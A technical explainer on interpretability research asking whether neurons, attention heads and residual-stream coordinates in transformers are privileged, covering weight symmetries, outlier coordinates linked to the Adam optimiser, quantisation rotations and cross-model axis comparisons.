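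Different tanh curves cannot cancel each other. If two networks without redundant neurons compute the same function, subtracting one from the other gives a sum of tanh curves and a constant that is zero for every x. Tanh curves with different incoming weights or constant terms are linearly independent unless one is the negative of the other, so each curve in one network must also appear in the other, possibly with both its sign and its outgoing weight reversed. A function computed by three non-redundant neurons therefore has exactly 48 sets of weights, from 6 orders of the neurons and 8 choices of sign.

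A network with redundant neurons has infinitely many equivalent versions, which have different weights but compute the same function. For example, two neurons that both compute tanh(2x) can have outgoing weights 3 and 1, or 10 and −6, because only the sum matters. Farrugia-Roberts showed that all the equivalent versions of a redundant network are connected, so the weights can change gradually from any version to any other without changing the function. A spare neuron can also replace another neuron. While the spare neuron's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can be changed to match the other neuron's, and then the outgoing weight can be shifted from the other neuron to the spare one. If half of the neurons would be enough to compute the function, a path of at most seven straight segments connects any two versions.

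Random weights almost never satisfy any of the four conditions exactly. But Farrugia-Roberts points out that trained weights are not random, and that training may favour solutions simple enough to need fewer neurons.

*Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output* (Fefferman and Markel, 1993) extended the uniqueness result to tanh networks with any number of layers. The output for all possible inputs determines the number of layers, their sizes and the weights, up to the same symmetries. Among other conditions, the theorem requires that the neurons' constant terms are non-zero and differ in absolute value within a layer, and it excludes certain exact ratios between weights. Typical networks meet these conditions. *Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability* (2020) later gave a complete answer for tanh, replacing conditions that came from the method of proof. This answer may not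 carry over to other functions, since the minimal conditions may depend on fine details of the nonlinearity, according to *Neural network identifiability for a family of sigmoidal nonlinearities* (2019).

ReLU is a case in point. Farrugia-Roberts cites uniqueness results for ReLU networks from 2020 to 2022, but ReLU has exceptions that tanh lacks. These two small networks compute the same function:

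ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x

ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(−x − 1) − 1 = x

The first network's neurons switch on or off at 0 and the second's at −1, so no reordering or rescaling turns one network into the other. Both networks are also as small as possible, because a single ReLU neuron always leaves a bend in the function. The two bends in each network cancel, so their locations can't be recovered from the function. GeLU neurons can replace the ReLU neurons in both equations, so transformers with GeLU have the same exceptions.

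Depth adds more exceptions. A second-layer neuron with input −ReLU(x) − 1 never switches on, because its input is never above −1, so its outgoing weight can be anything. Small changes to its incoming weights keep it off, so these exceptions don't require rare coincidences among the weights. Neurons that never switch off are also an exception. ReLU leaves their inputs unchanged, so we can mix them with one another like the coordinates of a linear layer, as long as the mixtures also stay positive.

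The uniqueness theorems require two networks to agree exactly on every possible input, but researchers usually compare networks that agree approximately on ordinary data. Approximate agreement constrains the neurons less, because most nonlinearities are nearly linear over part of their input range. For example, applying tanh to the inputs (0.1, −0.1) and then rotating by 45 degrees gives (0.1410, 0), while rotating first gives (0.1405, 0). Rotating inputs this small before a tanh layer and undoing the rotation afterwards would therefore barely change the result. How firmly a network's behaviour fixes its neurons depends on how often its data produces inputs outside the nearly linear range.

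### Attention heads as blocks

Attention also has a nonlinearity, the softmax, which turns a head's scores into attention weights. Each score is the dot product of a query and a key, so their coordinates are summed over before the softmax acts across positions. Rotating a head's queries and keys together leaves every score unchanged. So does multiplying the queries by any invertible matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose, such as doubling one query coordinate and halving the matching key coordinate. Averaging the values is linear, so the output matrix can undo any invertible linear change to them. The coordinates inside a head are therefore as arbitrary as those of the residual stream.

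The division into heads is privileged, because each head has its own softmax. Suppose two heads have one coordinate each. At some position their queries are (2, 0), and at another their keys are (1, 3), so the first head's score is 2 × 1 = 2 and the second's is 0 × 3 = 0. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees gives the queries (1.41, 1.41) and the keys (−1.41, 2.83), and the scores become −2 and 4. Their sum is still 2, but each softmax now receives a different score, so the heads attend differently. A layer with 12 heads of 64 coordinates therefore has 12 privileged blocks in the architectural sense, up to their order, and no privileged coordinates within them. As with duplicate neurons, there is an exception. If two heads had the same attention weights on every input, what they write could be redistributed between them without changing the network's output.

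Rotary position encoding, which most recent open models such as Llama and Qwen use, adds some structure inside the heads. It splits the coordinates of each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each pair rotates at a different speed. Because the query and key both rotate, their dot product depends on the distance between the two tokens.

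A change of axes now has to be compatible with all of these turns, so swapping two pairs no longer works. Suppose the first pair turns by 90 degrees per token and the second does not turn. If a query and a key one token apart are both (1, 0) in the first pair and zero elsewhere, their score is 0. If the same numbers are in the second pair, the score is 1. Mixing coordinates from different pairs fails for the same reason, and so does stretching one axis of a pair.

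Within each pair of coordinates, rotary encoding still allows us to turn the query and key by the same extra angle, or to multiply the query by some factor and divide the key by it, without changing the attention scores. It therefore privileges planes but no axes within them, and a head of 64 coordinates has 32 such planes. The encoding does not act on the values, so their coordinates remain arbitrary.

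### Neurons with a gate

The MLPs in most recent open language models are gated, which makes their neurons more complicated than the ones described so far. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, describe the anatomy of these neurons in the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Each neuron has two input projections, a gate vector and an up vector. Write g for the dot product of the gate vector with the stream, and u for that of the up vector. The neuron's activation is

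a = σ(g) × u

where σ is GeLU or a similar function called SiLU. The neuron then adds a times its value vector to the stream.

Take a neuron with gate vector (1, 0), up vector (0, 1) and GeLU as its gate function. For the stream (3, 4), g is 3 and u is 4, and the activation is about 12. For (3, −4), it is about −12. For (−3, 4), the gate is almost closed, and the activation is only −0.02. So unlike a ReLU neuron, a gated neuron can have large activations of either sign. It adds its value vector when the activation is positive and subtracts it when the activation is negative.

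Multiplying gate and up inputs entry by entry singles out neurons even without GeLU or SiLU. Suppose two neurons have gate inputs (1, 0) and up inputs (0, 1). Their product is (0, 0). Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees first gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), whose product is (−0.5, 0.5). No matrix can turn (0, 0) into (−0.5, 0.5).

With two input projections, it is less obvious which direction in the stream a neuron responds to. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the gate and up vectors are nearly at right angles, and that each sign of the activation has approximately one input direction. When g is large, σ(g) is close to g, so the activation is close to gu. Among streams of length 5, gu is 0 when (g, u) is (5, 0) or (0, 5), 12 when it is (3, 4), and largest, at 12.5, when it is (3.54, 3.54), halfway between the two vectors. Large positive activations therefore come from streams along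 the sum of the two vectors, and large negative ones from streams along their difference.

In the Gemma 3 4B model, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that activations cluster sharply around zero, with long tails on both sides. Large activations almost always occur when g is positive, and are positive about as often as negative. For 300 neurons from three layers, they averaged the directions of the inputs that produced large activations, and the averages were close to the predicted sum and difference.

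These two directions are only approximate, and they depend on a scale that the network's function does not fix. Multiplying the up vector by any non-zero number and dividing the value vector by the same number leaves the function unchanged but changes the direction of the sum of the up and gate vectors. The gate vector cannot be rescaled this way, because GeLU and SiLU do not allow it. If the up vector in the example became (0, 10), the sum would point almost entirely along the second axis, although the neuron would still respond most strongly to streams halfway between the two vectors. Scaling both vectors to the same length before adding them avoids the problem. Rescaling does not change the plane that the two vectors span, so the plane is better defined than either direction within it.

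One of the permitted factors is −1, which reverses both the up vector and the value vector and flips the sign of every activation. Which sign counts as positive is therefore a convention, but the two signs still have different input directions and opposite effects on the stream, so Shabalin and Piotrowski treat each gated neuron as two features. By that count, an MLP layer in Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons but 20,480 candidate units.

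## Why do some residual-stream coordinates stand out after training?

Tim Dettmers reported that in large transformers a few residual coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than those of any other coordinate. The symmetry argument does not predict this. If the axes were arbitrary, the entries of a stream vector would look like random draws, and the largest of 1,280 entries would typically be about 3.5 times their root mean square.

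Elhage and colleagues looked for outlier coordinates in the residual stream of their 200-million-parameter model. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its absolute value ever exceeded 6 in a batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens. A typical layer had 20 to 60 outliers among its 1,280 coordinates, and the number grew with depth. Other thresholds gave similar results, but the researchers also wanted a measure that didn't depend on a threshold.

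### The kurtosis test

They chose kurtosis, which measures how much a list of numbers is dominated by a few extreme entries. It is the average fourth power of the entries' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of the average squared deviation. For example, if 99 of 100 entries are 1 or −1 in roughly equal numbers and the other is 10, the average squared deviation is about 2 and the average fourth power is about 100, so the kurtosis is about 100/4 = 25. Without the 10, it would be about 1. Numbers drawn from a normal distribution have a kurtosis of about 3.

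Features in random directions should also give a kurtosis of 3, the value for a normal distribution. In a space with many dimensions, the entries of a randomly oriented feature look like a normal sample, because drawing every entry from the same normal distribution and then scaling the vector to the right length gives a random direction. An activation vector is a sum of such features, and a sum of independent normal numbers is itself normal, however many features are active and however strong they are. Elhage and colleagues computed the kurtosis of the stream's entries at each token and averaged over many tokens.

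"Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream" reports that the kurtosis of a trained model's residual-stream activations was far above 3, the value for a Gaussian distribution. Applying a fixed random rotation to the same activations lowered the kurtosis to almost exactly 3, so the extreme values depended on the axes in which the model stored its stream. Those axes were therefore privileged in the outcome sense, though this test doesn't identify the cause.

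A kurtosis of 3 would not have shown that the residual coordinates have no special role. If each coordinate carried its own feature, and each feature's strength were normally distributed across inputs, the kurtosis would still be 3. Elhage and colleagues thought this unlikely because they expect many features to be sparse, meaning absent from most inputs. The test can also miss a slight alignment of many features with the coordinates, since their contributions to each coordinate add up to something close to normal. A high kurtosis means only that some coordinates are unusually large, and they may not represent anything.

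### Training with rotated axes

LayerNorm was one possible cause, so the researchers trained a model with a modified version that neither subtracts the average nor gives each coordinate its own gain. This model's residual stream was, if anything, slightly more heavy-tailed than with standard LayerNorm, so these two features were not needed to produce the outliers.

Rounding was another possible cause. The forward-pass check had already shown that a trained model works equally well in rotated axes, but rounding could still have affected the weights during training. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in. In the first, every layer applied the same rotation when it read from the stream and the reverse rotation when it wrote, so all the layers computed in one shared set of axes, different from the stream's. In the second, every read and every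 write had its own random rotation, so no two layers shared their axes.

Both models reached essentially the same loss as the ordinary one, and both had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3 in the stream. In the shared-rotation model, however, the heavy tails reappeared when the researchers rotated the vectors into the axes that the layers used. The model with independent rotations had only small tails when measured this way, mostly in early layers.

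These results are strong evidence against rounding as the cause. Layers add their outputs in the stream's own axes, so if rounding in those additions had favoured certain coordinates, the outliers should have appeared in those axes. Instead, they appeared in the axes in which the layers stored their weights, and they were large only when those axes were the same for all layers. A single layer seems to favour its own axes slightly, and the effect builds up when other layers favour the same ones.

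### One Adam step in two sets of axes

Elhage and colleagues considered the Adam optimiser the most likely remaining explanation. An optimiser trains a network by repeatedly computing the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and adjusting the weights to reduce the loss. Plain gradient descent changes each weight by a fixed multiple of its gradient. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. On the first step, once Adam has corrected for starting both averages at zero, they equal g and g², where g is the current gradient. The result is therefore g/√(g²), which is 1 or −1 for any nonzero g.

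Suppose two weights have the gradient (3, 4). Leaving out the step size and the minus sign, the first step is:

Gradient descent: (3, 4)

Adam: (3/3, 4/4) = (1, 1)

Now store the same two weights in axes aligned with the gradient, which are the axes (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) from the introduction. The gradient becomes (5, 0):

Gradient descent: (5, 0), which is (3, 4) in the original axes

Adam: (1, 0), which is (0.6, 0.8) in the original axes

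Gradient descent takes the same step in either set of axes, but Adam's two steps point in different directions. They differ by only 8 degrees here, but the difference can be much larger. If the gradient in the new axes were (5, 0.01), Adam would move equally far along both axes. Its step would be (1, 1), which is (−0.2, 1.4) in the original axes and 53 degrees away from the step it would take using those axes.

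Each entry of a neuron's value vector writes to one residual coordinate, so Adam's running averages for these weights are tied to individual coordinates. If we rotate the residual stream along with the weights that read from and write to it, the network computes the same function, but Adam trains it differently.

*Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) calls an optimiser rotation-equivariant if rotating the starting weights and the loss function together rotates every later step in the same way. Gradient descent has this property and Adam does not. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, proves a more general result for pairs of matrices that share a set of coordinates, as two layers do in the residual stream. An optimiser that applies one fixed function to every entry of the gradient is equivariant only if that function is linear.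 A nonlinear function singles out the coordinates, much as the elementwise nonlinearity in an MLP singles out its neurons. Adam is still equivariant to reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs.

Singh also tested this inside attention heads, whose query and key coordinates are arbitrary for the same reason as those of the stream. Singh trained two copies of a transformer that initially computed the same function, but with each head's queries and keys rotated in one copy. With Adam, the copies diverged on the first step, and by the end of training the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56 per cent. With gradient descent, they stayed equivalent apart from rounding noise. This confirms that Adam is sensitive to arbitrary axes, but not that this sensitivity creates outliers, which would require comparing the activations of models trained with different optimisers.

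### Replacing Adam

In one such comparison, which *S2D* (2026) cites in its case against Adam, researchers trained a 12-million-parameter transformer on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small batch of data at each step. The SGD run used momentum, a running average of past gradients that preserves equivariance. With Adam, the kurtosis rose to more than 100 above the normal distribution's value of 3. With SGD it stayed at about 3 throughout, although SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. The comparison shows that the outliers are avoidable in a small model. But the longer training run and other differences between SGD and Adam, besides how they treat axes, could also explain the result.

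*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduces a cleaner control called OrthoAdam. It rotates each gradient with a fixed random matrix, computes Adam's step in the rotated axes, and rotates the step back. The optimiser is still Adam, but its special axes no longer match those in which the model stores its weights.

They trained GPT-2 models with about 130 million parameters. Most runs used a single gain for the whole stream and a modified softmax that lets a head's attention weights sum to less than one. The last column gives perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

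| Optimiser | Softmax | Gains | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Modified | Single | 140 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp (Adam without the average of the gradient) | Modified | Single | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum, 8 times as many steps | Modified | Single | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum, 8 times as many steps | Modified | Single | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | Modified | Single | 3.0 | 26.8 |
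| OrthoAdam | Ordinary | Single | 323 | 27.3 |
| OrthoAdam | Modified | One per coordinate | 381 | 26.7 |

The first five rows are the best evidence that Adam's axes matter, since OrthoAdam removed the outliers with almost no increase in perplexity. In a 1.4-billion-parameter model, OrthoAdam and the modified softmax together reduced kurtosis on tokens after the first from 352 to 3.0.

The last two rows are inconsistent with Adam being the only cause. The row with separate gains is easier to explain. Each coordinate's gain is its own parameter, so during training the optimiser can adjust a single coordinate through its gain, whatever axes it uses for the matrices. This is possible even though separate gains don't privilege the coordinates in the architectural sense.

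The symmetry argument doesn't explain why the ordinary softmax's outliers line up with the axes, because the softmax never acts on single residual coordinates. In longer runs of the 130-million-parameter GPT-2 model with the ordinary softmax, OrthoAdam reduced the kurtosis from 142 to 20 on later tokens, but only from 515 to 446 on the first token. In a Llama-2 model of the same size, OrthoAdam had no effect on later tokens unless Kaul and colleagues also changed the softmax.

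He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, also found that optimiser and architecture interact. In a model with 125 million parameters and ordinary LayerNorm, they replaced Adam with SOAP, which runs Adam in axes computed from the gradients. This reduced their version of kurtosis, which has a minimum of 1, from 61.4 to 5.1. Lower learning rates also reduced the outliers, as did a setting that weakens Adam's separate scaling of each weight. Replacing the normalisation layers removed most of the outliers even with Adam. At 7 billion parameters, the standard model's kurtosis passed 600, while the redesigned model's stayed below 10 with the same loss.

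He and colleagues connect the outliers with inputs whose activation vectors become too similar. Suppose two inputs both produce the vector (1, 1). Rotating by 45 degrees turns both vectors into (1.41, 0), and the kurtosis, by their measure, rises from 1 to 2. The vectors are as similar as before, but one large coordinate has replaced two moderate, correlated ones. Similar activation vectors make large outliers possible, and the choice of axes determines whether they appear. This fits the finding that the strength of the connection depends on the optimiser.

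### Muon and Shampoo

Muon, a recent optimiser that developers have used for some large models, provides another test. It treats the gradient of a weight matrix as a whole, decomposing it into perpendicular directions with a strength for each and setting all the non-zero strengths to one. For a gradient with the single row (3, 4), this gives (0.6, 0.8), and in the rotated axes it gives (1, 0), which is the same step. Singh proves that Muon is equivariant, as is Shampoo, an older optimiser that also works on whole matrices. If outliers arose only because Adam treats each weight separately, neither Muon nor Shampoo should produce them.

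In *Beyond Outliers* (2025), Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues trained models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters with six optimisers and measured outliers as the ratio of a vector's largest absolute entry to its median one. Muon had the lowest ratio, as expected, but Shampoo had the highest, above AdamW, the usual variant of Adam. Raising the learning rate increased the ratio for every optimiser. These results are a difficulty for the simple account, but not a decisive one, because the researchers took their measurements at the end of the network, and He and colleagues found that the most extreme outliers rarely occur in the final layers.

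Models trained with Muon are not a clean test either, because developers typically use Muon only for weight matrices and train the embeddings and biases with Adam, according to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026). The embeddings write directly to the residual stream, so Adam still acts on its coordinates. Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, was trained with a variant of Muon, so large models without Adam-trained matrices exist. A smaller comparison in *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) found little difference in activation kurtosis between models optimised with Muon and with Adam. Kurtosis was lower with Muon on four of eight benchmarks, slightly lower with Adam on two, and about equal on the other two.

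### Rotating before quantisation

Outliers have mattered to engineers mainly because of quantisation, which stores numbers with few bits. A simple 4-bit scheme has seven equal steps on each side of zero, up to the largest absolute value in the vector. For the vector (20, 1, −1, 1), each step is about 2.9, so the three small entries round to zero.

Rotating the vector before rounding can spread the outlier over all the entries. One such rotation gives (10.5, 8.5, 10.5, 10.5). The steps are now 1.5, so rounding gives (10.5, 9, 10.5, 10.5). Rotating back gives (20.25, 0.75, −0.75, 0.75), which is close to the original. QuaRot uses fixed rotations of this kind, while SpinQuant learns its rotations. He and colleagues point out that both methods add some computation each time the model runs, whereas an optimiser like SOAP avoids the outliers during training.

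However, how well a model quantises is a poor guide to how many outliers it has. Vlassis and colleagues trained their models to the same loss, then rounded weights and activations to 4 bits. The Shampoo models generally lost the least accuracy despite their high outlier ratios. At 1.5 billion parameters, average accuracy on three benchmarks was 64 per cent for Shampoo, 63 for AdamW and 48 for Muon. The error that each layer passed on and amplified mattered more than the error from rounding any single layer.

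The rotation example also shows a limit of the kurtosis test. Rotation removes the outlier but preserves the vector's length and its large component, which no longer lies along an axis. Similarly, a value of 432 in one coordinate could spread over 768 coordinates as about 16 in each. If the kurtosis is 3 after a change of optimiser, no large direction lies along an axis, but one might still exist at an angle to the axes.

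### What the large coordinates do

Some researchers think models need a direction with very large values. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found fixed coordinates with large values on almost all tokens in open models including Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS. In the largest Qwen3 model, coordinate 1,423 is large on most tokens and exceeds 1,000 on the first. The researchers argue that these outliers work together with normalisation, so that a layer can shrink all the other coordinates by writing a large value to one. For example, RMSNorm turns (3, 4, 0) into (1.04, 1.39, 0), but it turns (3, 4, 100) into (0.05, 0.07, 1.73).

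The gains support this reading. In one model, the outlier coordinate had a gain as low as 0.004, while most gains were close to 1, so the large value hardly reached the next layer. Clipping the activations of a 2-billion-parameter model at 100 made training fail, and clipping them at 1,000 raised the final loss slightly. But adding a small gate after each normalisation layer, which let the model rescale its activations directly, reduced the largest activation from 2,800 to 430 and improved the loss. The gated model was still trained with Adam, so Adam alone does not force outliers of the usual size.

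*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) reached a similar view by splitting the stream into a scratch channel for computation and a protected channel from which the model produced its output. Models with 160 and 290 million parameters still developed an outlier in the protected channel, and it was smaller than in a standard model but more concentrated on the first token. All of the models used the same optimiser, so the experiment cannot separate the need for a large direction from Adam's tendency to favour an axis.

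The need for rescaling would explain why a large direction exists, but not why it lies along an axis. RMSNorm's scaling factor depends only on the vector's length, so a large component in any direction would shrink the rest equally well. One possible reason for the alignment is that each coordinate has a separate gain, so a single small gain can shrink an outlier that lies on one coordinate. Another is that Adam scales each weight's update separately.

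Changing only Adam's axes removed the outliers in otherwise identical models, which is strong evidence that Adam contributes to the alignment. The evidence that it is the sole cause is weak, because outliers returned with the ordinary softmax and separate gains, and Shampoo gave an unexpected result. These studies also don't show step by step how Adam's updates produce outliers in the same few coordinates across many layers. A more decisive test would be to train a large model with an equivariant optimiser for every parameter, including the embeddings, and measure both the kurtosis and the size of the largest direction in every layer.

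## Do separately trained networks arrive at the same axes?

Outliers distinguish a few residual coordinates, which leaves open whether the other thousand or so are also distinctive. One way to test this is to train a second network from different random starting weights and look for the same axes there. If the axes are arbitrary, the second network's axes should lie at random angles to the first network's. If some axes do reappear, something the two runs share must determine them, such as the data, the task, the architecture or the optimiser. This test uses the convergence version of the outcome sense of "privileged", so a recurring axis need not mean anything to a person.

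### Matching units and turning the axes

A network works equally well with its units (neurons or residual coordinates) in a different order, so any comparison between networks must first pair them up. Suppose two networks with two units each are run on a French question, a French statement, an English question and an English statement. In network A, the first unit responds to French, with activations (1, 1, −1, −1), and the second to questions, with (1, −1, 1, −1). Network B has the same two units in the opposite order. Pairing each unit in A with the most similar unit in B gives a correlation of 1 for both pairs.

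Rotating B's activations by 45 degrees changes its units to (0, −1.41, 1.41, 0) and (1.41, 0, 0, −1.41), and the best correlation with either of A's units drops to 0.71. The rotation doesn't change the distances between the four sentences in B, so only the choice of axes can explain the drop. If B's axes had already been at a random angle to A's, another random rotation would not have changed the correlation on average.

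In a real layer, each unit is matched with the best of hundreds or thousands of candidates, so considerable correlation remains even after a random rotation. The evidence is therefore the gap in correlation between the original axes and rotated ones. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, draw a random rotation and apply varying fractions of it, from none to all. If the match worsens steadily as the fraction grows, the two sets of axes are related.

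They also changed how units are paired. If each unit is paired with the most similar unit in the other network, a wide network can look similar to networks that have nothing in common. Suppose X and Y are two such networks with three units each, and Z contains copies of all six. X and Y each match Z perfectly but don't match each other at all. Soft matching instead gives each network a total weight of 1, split evenly among its units. Each unit in X has a weight of 1/3, but its copy in Z can take only 1/6, so half of X's weight has to go to units unlike its own. The score for X and Z is then 0.5.

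### Image networks and sensory cortex

The first results for image networks looked contradictory. Brown and colleagues took a small convolutional network with 92 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and rotated the inputs to its nonlinearities one layer at a time. After each rotation, they froze the layers up to that point and retrained the rest. The retrained networks were about as inaccurate as networks whose frozen layers had random, untrained weights.

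To compare runs, they trained pairs of ResNet-20 image networks from different starting weights and matched neurons between the two networks to maximize the total correlation. They also widened the networks, up to 32 times, because infinitely wide networks should converge on the same neurons. The correlation hardly changed with width and stayed far from 1. At all but the narrowest widths, two untrained networks were more correlated than two trained ones. Which axes a network uses therefore matters a great deal to that network, but another run can do equally well with different axes.

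Khosla and Williams found more support for shared axes, using a partly similar setup. They compared ResNet-20 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights, and the match between networks fell steadily as they rotated one network's axes. The same happened between ResNet-20 and VGG-16, a different architecture, and between networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with more categories. The match fell this way in both early and late layers.

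The two findings are compatible because they use different baselines. Brown and colleagues tested whether the neurons of two runs were nearly identical and whether training made them more alike. Training changes the whole arrangement of a network's activations, so comparing trained and untrained networks mixes changes in the axes with other changes. Rotating a trained network changes only the axes. Measured against that baseline, independently trained image networks share their axes more than would be expected by chance, but far from completely.

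The shared structure is visible in the first layer of an image network. Khosla and Williams plotted the 64 first-layer filters of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and many of them detect edges at particular angles. After a random rotation of the filters, there was little sign of edge detection.

The same researchers compared image classifiers with brain scans of people looking at 1,000 photographs. Linear prediction of the brain responses, which allows any mixture of a network's units, gave similar scores for all the networks and brain regions. Soft matching showed that convolutional networks fitted the ventral visual stream, the pathway associated with object recognition, better than transformers did, and that all the classifiers fitted this pathway better than the other two in the study.

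In a 2025 conference presentation, *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues asked whether the tuning of individual units in the brain is as arbitrary as rotation-blind methods assume. The full paper appeared under the same title in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. According to de Varda and colleagues, it found that sensory cortices and networks for vision and hearing match one another better in their original axes than in rotated ones, and that the original axes are much closer to the best possible rotation than they are in language models. Brain scans cannot settle what single cells do, because each voxel, the unit in these comparisons, is a small block of tissue containing a very large number of cells.

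### Twelve language models

De Varda and colleagues ran the rotation test on the residual coordinates of 12 language models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. Nine are transformers, from the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia families, and three are Mamba models, which have no attention. Each model read 627 sentences, and the researchers averaged each coordinate over the tokens in each sentence. They left out the first token because its activations were far larger than those of other tokens in most models and had inflated the results.

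They compared the 160-million-parameter Pythia model with the other 11 models and with a copy of itself trained from another random start. For each coordinate in one model, they used one set of sentences to find the most correlated coordinate in the other model, then measured their correlation on a separate set. The correlation averaged 0.27 in the original axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The difference was 0.021 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027), and it was positive in all 12 pairs of models.

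The effect is reliable but small. A correlation of 0.25 remains when the axes are random, because the models arrange the sentences similarly and each coordinate is matched to the best of many candidates. Only another 0.02 depends on the axes. The two copies of the reference model had a higher correlation, 0.30, but rotation reduced it by about as much as it did for the other pairs. Sharing an architecture therefore made the activations more similar but did not noticeably improve the alignment of the axes.

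The researchers used the same procedure with two other kinds of target. One was brain activity recorded in the language network, a set of frontal and temporal areas, while people read the sentences. The other was a set of linguistic labels and ratings, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word's meaning is.

| Target | Original minus rotated axes | Original axes better in |
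|---|---|---|
| Other language models | 0.021 | 12 of 12 pairs |
| Brain activity, 384 sentences | 0.011 | 12 of 12 models |
| Brain activity, 243 sentences | 0.019 | 12 of 12 models |
| Endings of invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 models |
| Grammatical and ungrammatical sentences | 0.018 | 12 of 12 models |
| Categories, such as caterpillars being insects | 0.046 | 10 of 12 models |
| Ratings of words for the six senses | 0.054 | 11 of 12 models |
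| Ratings of words for emotion | 0.032 | 9 of 12 models |

The brain figures look small partly because brain scans are noisy. The correlations were only 0.065 and 0.071 in the original axes, and even the most reliable 20 per cent of voxels correlated with themselves across repeated sessions at 0.09 and 0.13 on average. Rotation reduced the original correlations by 17 per cent in the first experiment and 27 per cent in the second.

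Next, de Varda and colleagues searched for the best rotation on one part of the data and scored it on another. It beat the original axes on every target in all 12 models. For the brain data, the correlations across the whole language network in the first experiment were 0.037 for random axes, 0.044 for the original axes and 0.057 for the best rotation. In the second experiment they were 0.036, 0.047 and 0.067. Both times the original axes were about a third of the way from random to best. For the linguistic targets, a single rotation shared by all 16 tasks gave correlations between 0.58 and 0.78, and it beat the original axes by more than it did on the brain data.

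It is less surprising that one rotation can serve all 16 tasks given that the tasks involve only 23 labels and ratings, while even the smallest streams have 768 axes. The result still shows that the stream contains directions that track these properties well, and that most of those directions are not residual coordinates. De Varda and colleagues call the coordinates "partially canonical".

They also fitted linear readouts, weighted sums of the coordinates that predict each linguistic property, and used kurtosis to measure how concentrated the weights were. In every model, the weights were more concentrated on a few coordinates in the original axes than after random rotations. A readout that depends on few coordinates might interfere less with others, which could lead training to favour such axes, but the researchers did not test for interference.

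Outliers may account for some of the gap. Suppose one of 768 coordinates has a standard deviation across sentences 12 times that of each of the others. After a random rotation, each axis gets about 144/768 = 0.19 units of variance from that coordinate and about 1 from all the others combined. The rotated axes' correlations with anything the ordinary coordinates carry are then only 1/√1.19 = 0.92 times what they would be without the outlier. That would be enough to lower 0.27 to 0.25, even if no ordinary coordinate recurred across models. De Varda and colleagues put all units on the same scale before correlating them, but this removes the problem only if they rescaled before the rotation.

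The advantage of the original axes grows during training. The researchers compared two runs of each of five sizes of Pythia model, from 14 to 410 million parameters, at 29 checkpoints. The advantage averaged 0.003 with random weights, indistinguishable from zero, and reached 0.014 by the end of training. Most of the increase came after step 30,000 of 143,000. In the two largest sizes, a similarity measure that ignores rotation rose throughout training, while the axis-by-axis match peaked between steps 500 and 2,000 and then fell. Two runs can therefore become more similar in how they arrange sentences while their individual coordinates match less well.

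### An almost random rotation

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), a single-author preprint, seems to contradict this. McCann compared nine Pythia models that differed only in their random seeds, each with 70 million parameters and 512 residual coordinates, and found the rotation R that best turned one model's activations into another's. McCann concluded that R is indistinguishable from a rotation drawn uniformly at random.

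One piece of evidence is the distance between R and the identity matrix I, which leaves every axis in place. For a rotation in d dimensions,

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R)

where tr(R) is the sum of the diagonal entries, and each diagonal entry is the cosine of the angle between a coordinate axis in one model and the axis with the same number in the other. For a random rotation these cosines average about zero, so the distance should be √(2 × 512) = 32. McCann measured 31.99.

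However, two models with exactly the same axes in a different order would also give about 32, because shuffling leaves few entries in their old places and makes the diagonal almost all zeros. The measurement therefore shows only that coordinate 17 in one model does not correspond to coordinate 17 in the other, as expected.

McCann's second test has the same weakness. It compares the eigenvalues of R with those of random rotations, which are spread almost evenly around the unit circle. The eigenvalues of a permutation of 512 coordinates are also spread almost evenly, because each cycle of length k contributes k equally spaced points. By the test's standard, the difference between a permutation and a random rotation would be negligible.

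McCann also looked for the reordering of the axes that came closest to R, and found a distance of 29.6. Using the matched entries in the formula instead of the diagonal ones gives an average cosine of 0.144 between paired axes, or an angle of about 82 degrees. The cosine would be 1 if the axes had recurred exactly. The two models' residual coordinates are therefore almost entirely different, whichever way we pair them.

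McCann attributes the improvement from 32 to 29.6 entirely to the freedom to choose the best pairing, which may be slightly too strong. In a random rotation of 512 dimensions, the largest entry in each row averages about 0.135, and no one-to-one pairing can average more than that. The observed value is slightly higher, at 0.144. The excess would disappear if the pairing also allowed axes to match with reversed sign, but it is in the same direction as the effect de Varda and colleagues found, and of a similar size.

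Both results can therefore be true. The coordinates of two language models are close to randomly rotated relative to one another, and de Varda and colleagues report a match only a few per cent better than random. McCann's tests assess the rotation as a whole and have little power to detect an advantage that small, whereas de Varda and colleagues average over many units and sentences and compare the same activations before and after rotation.

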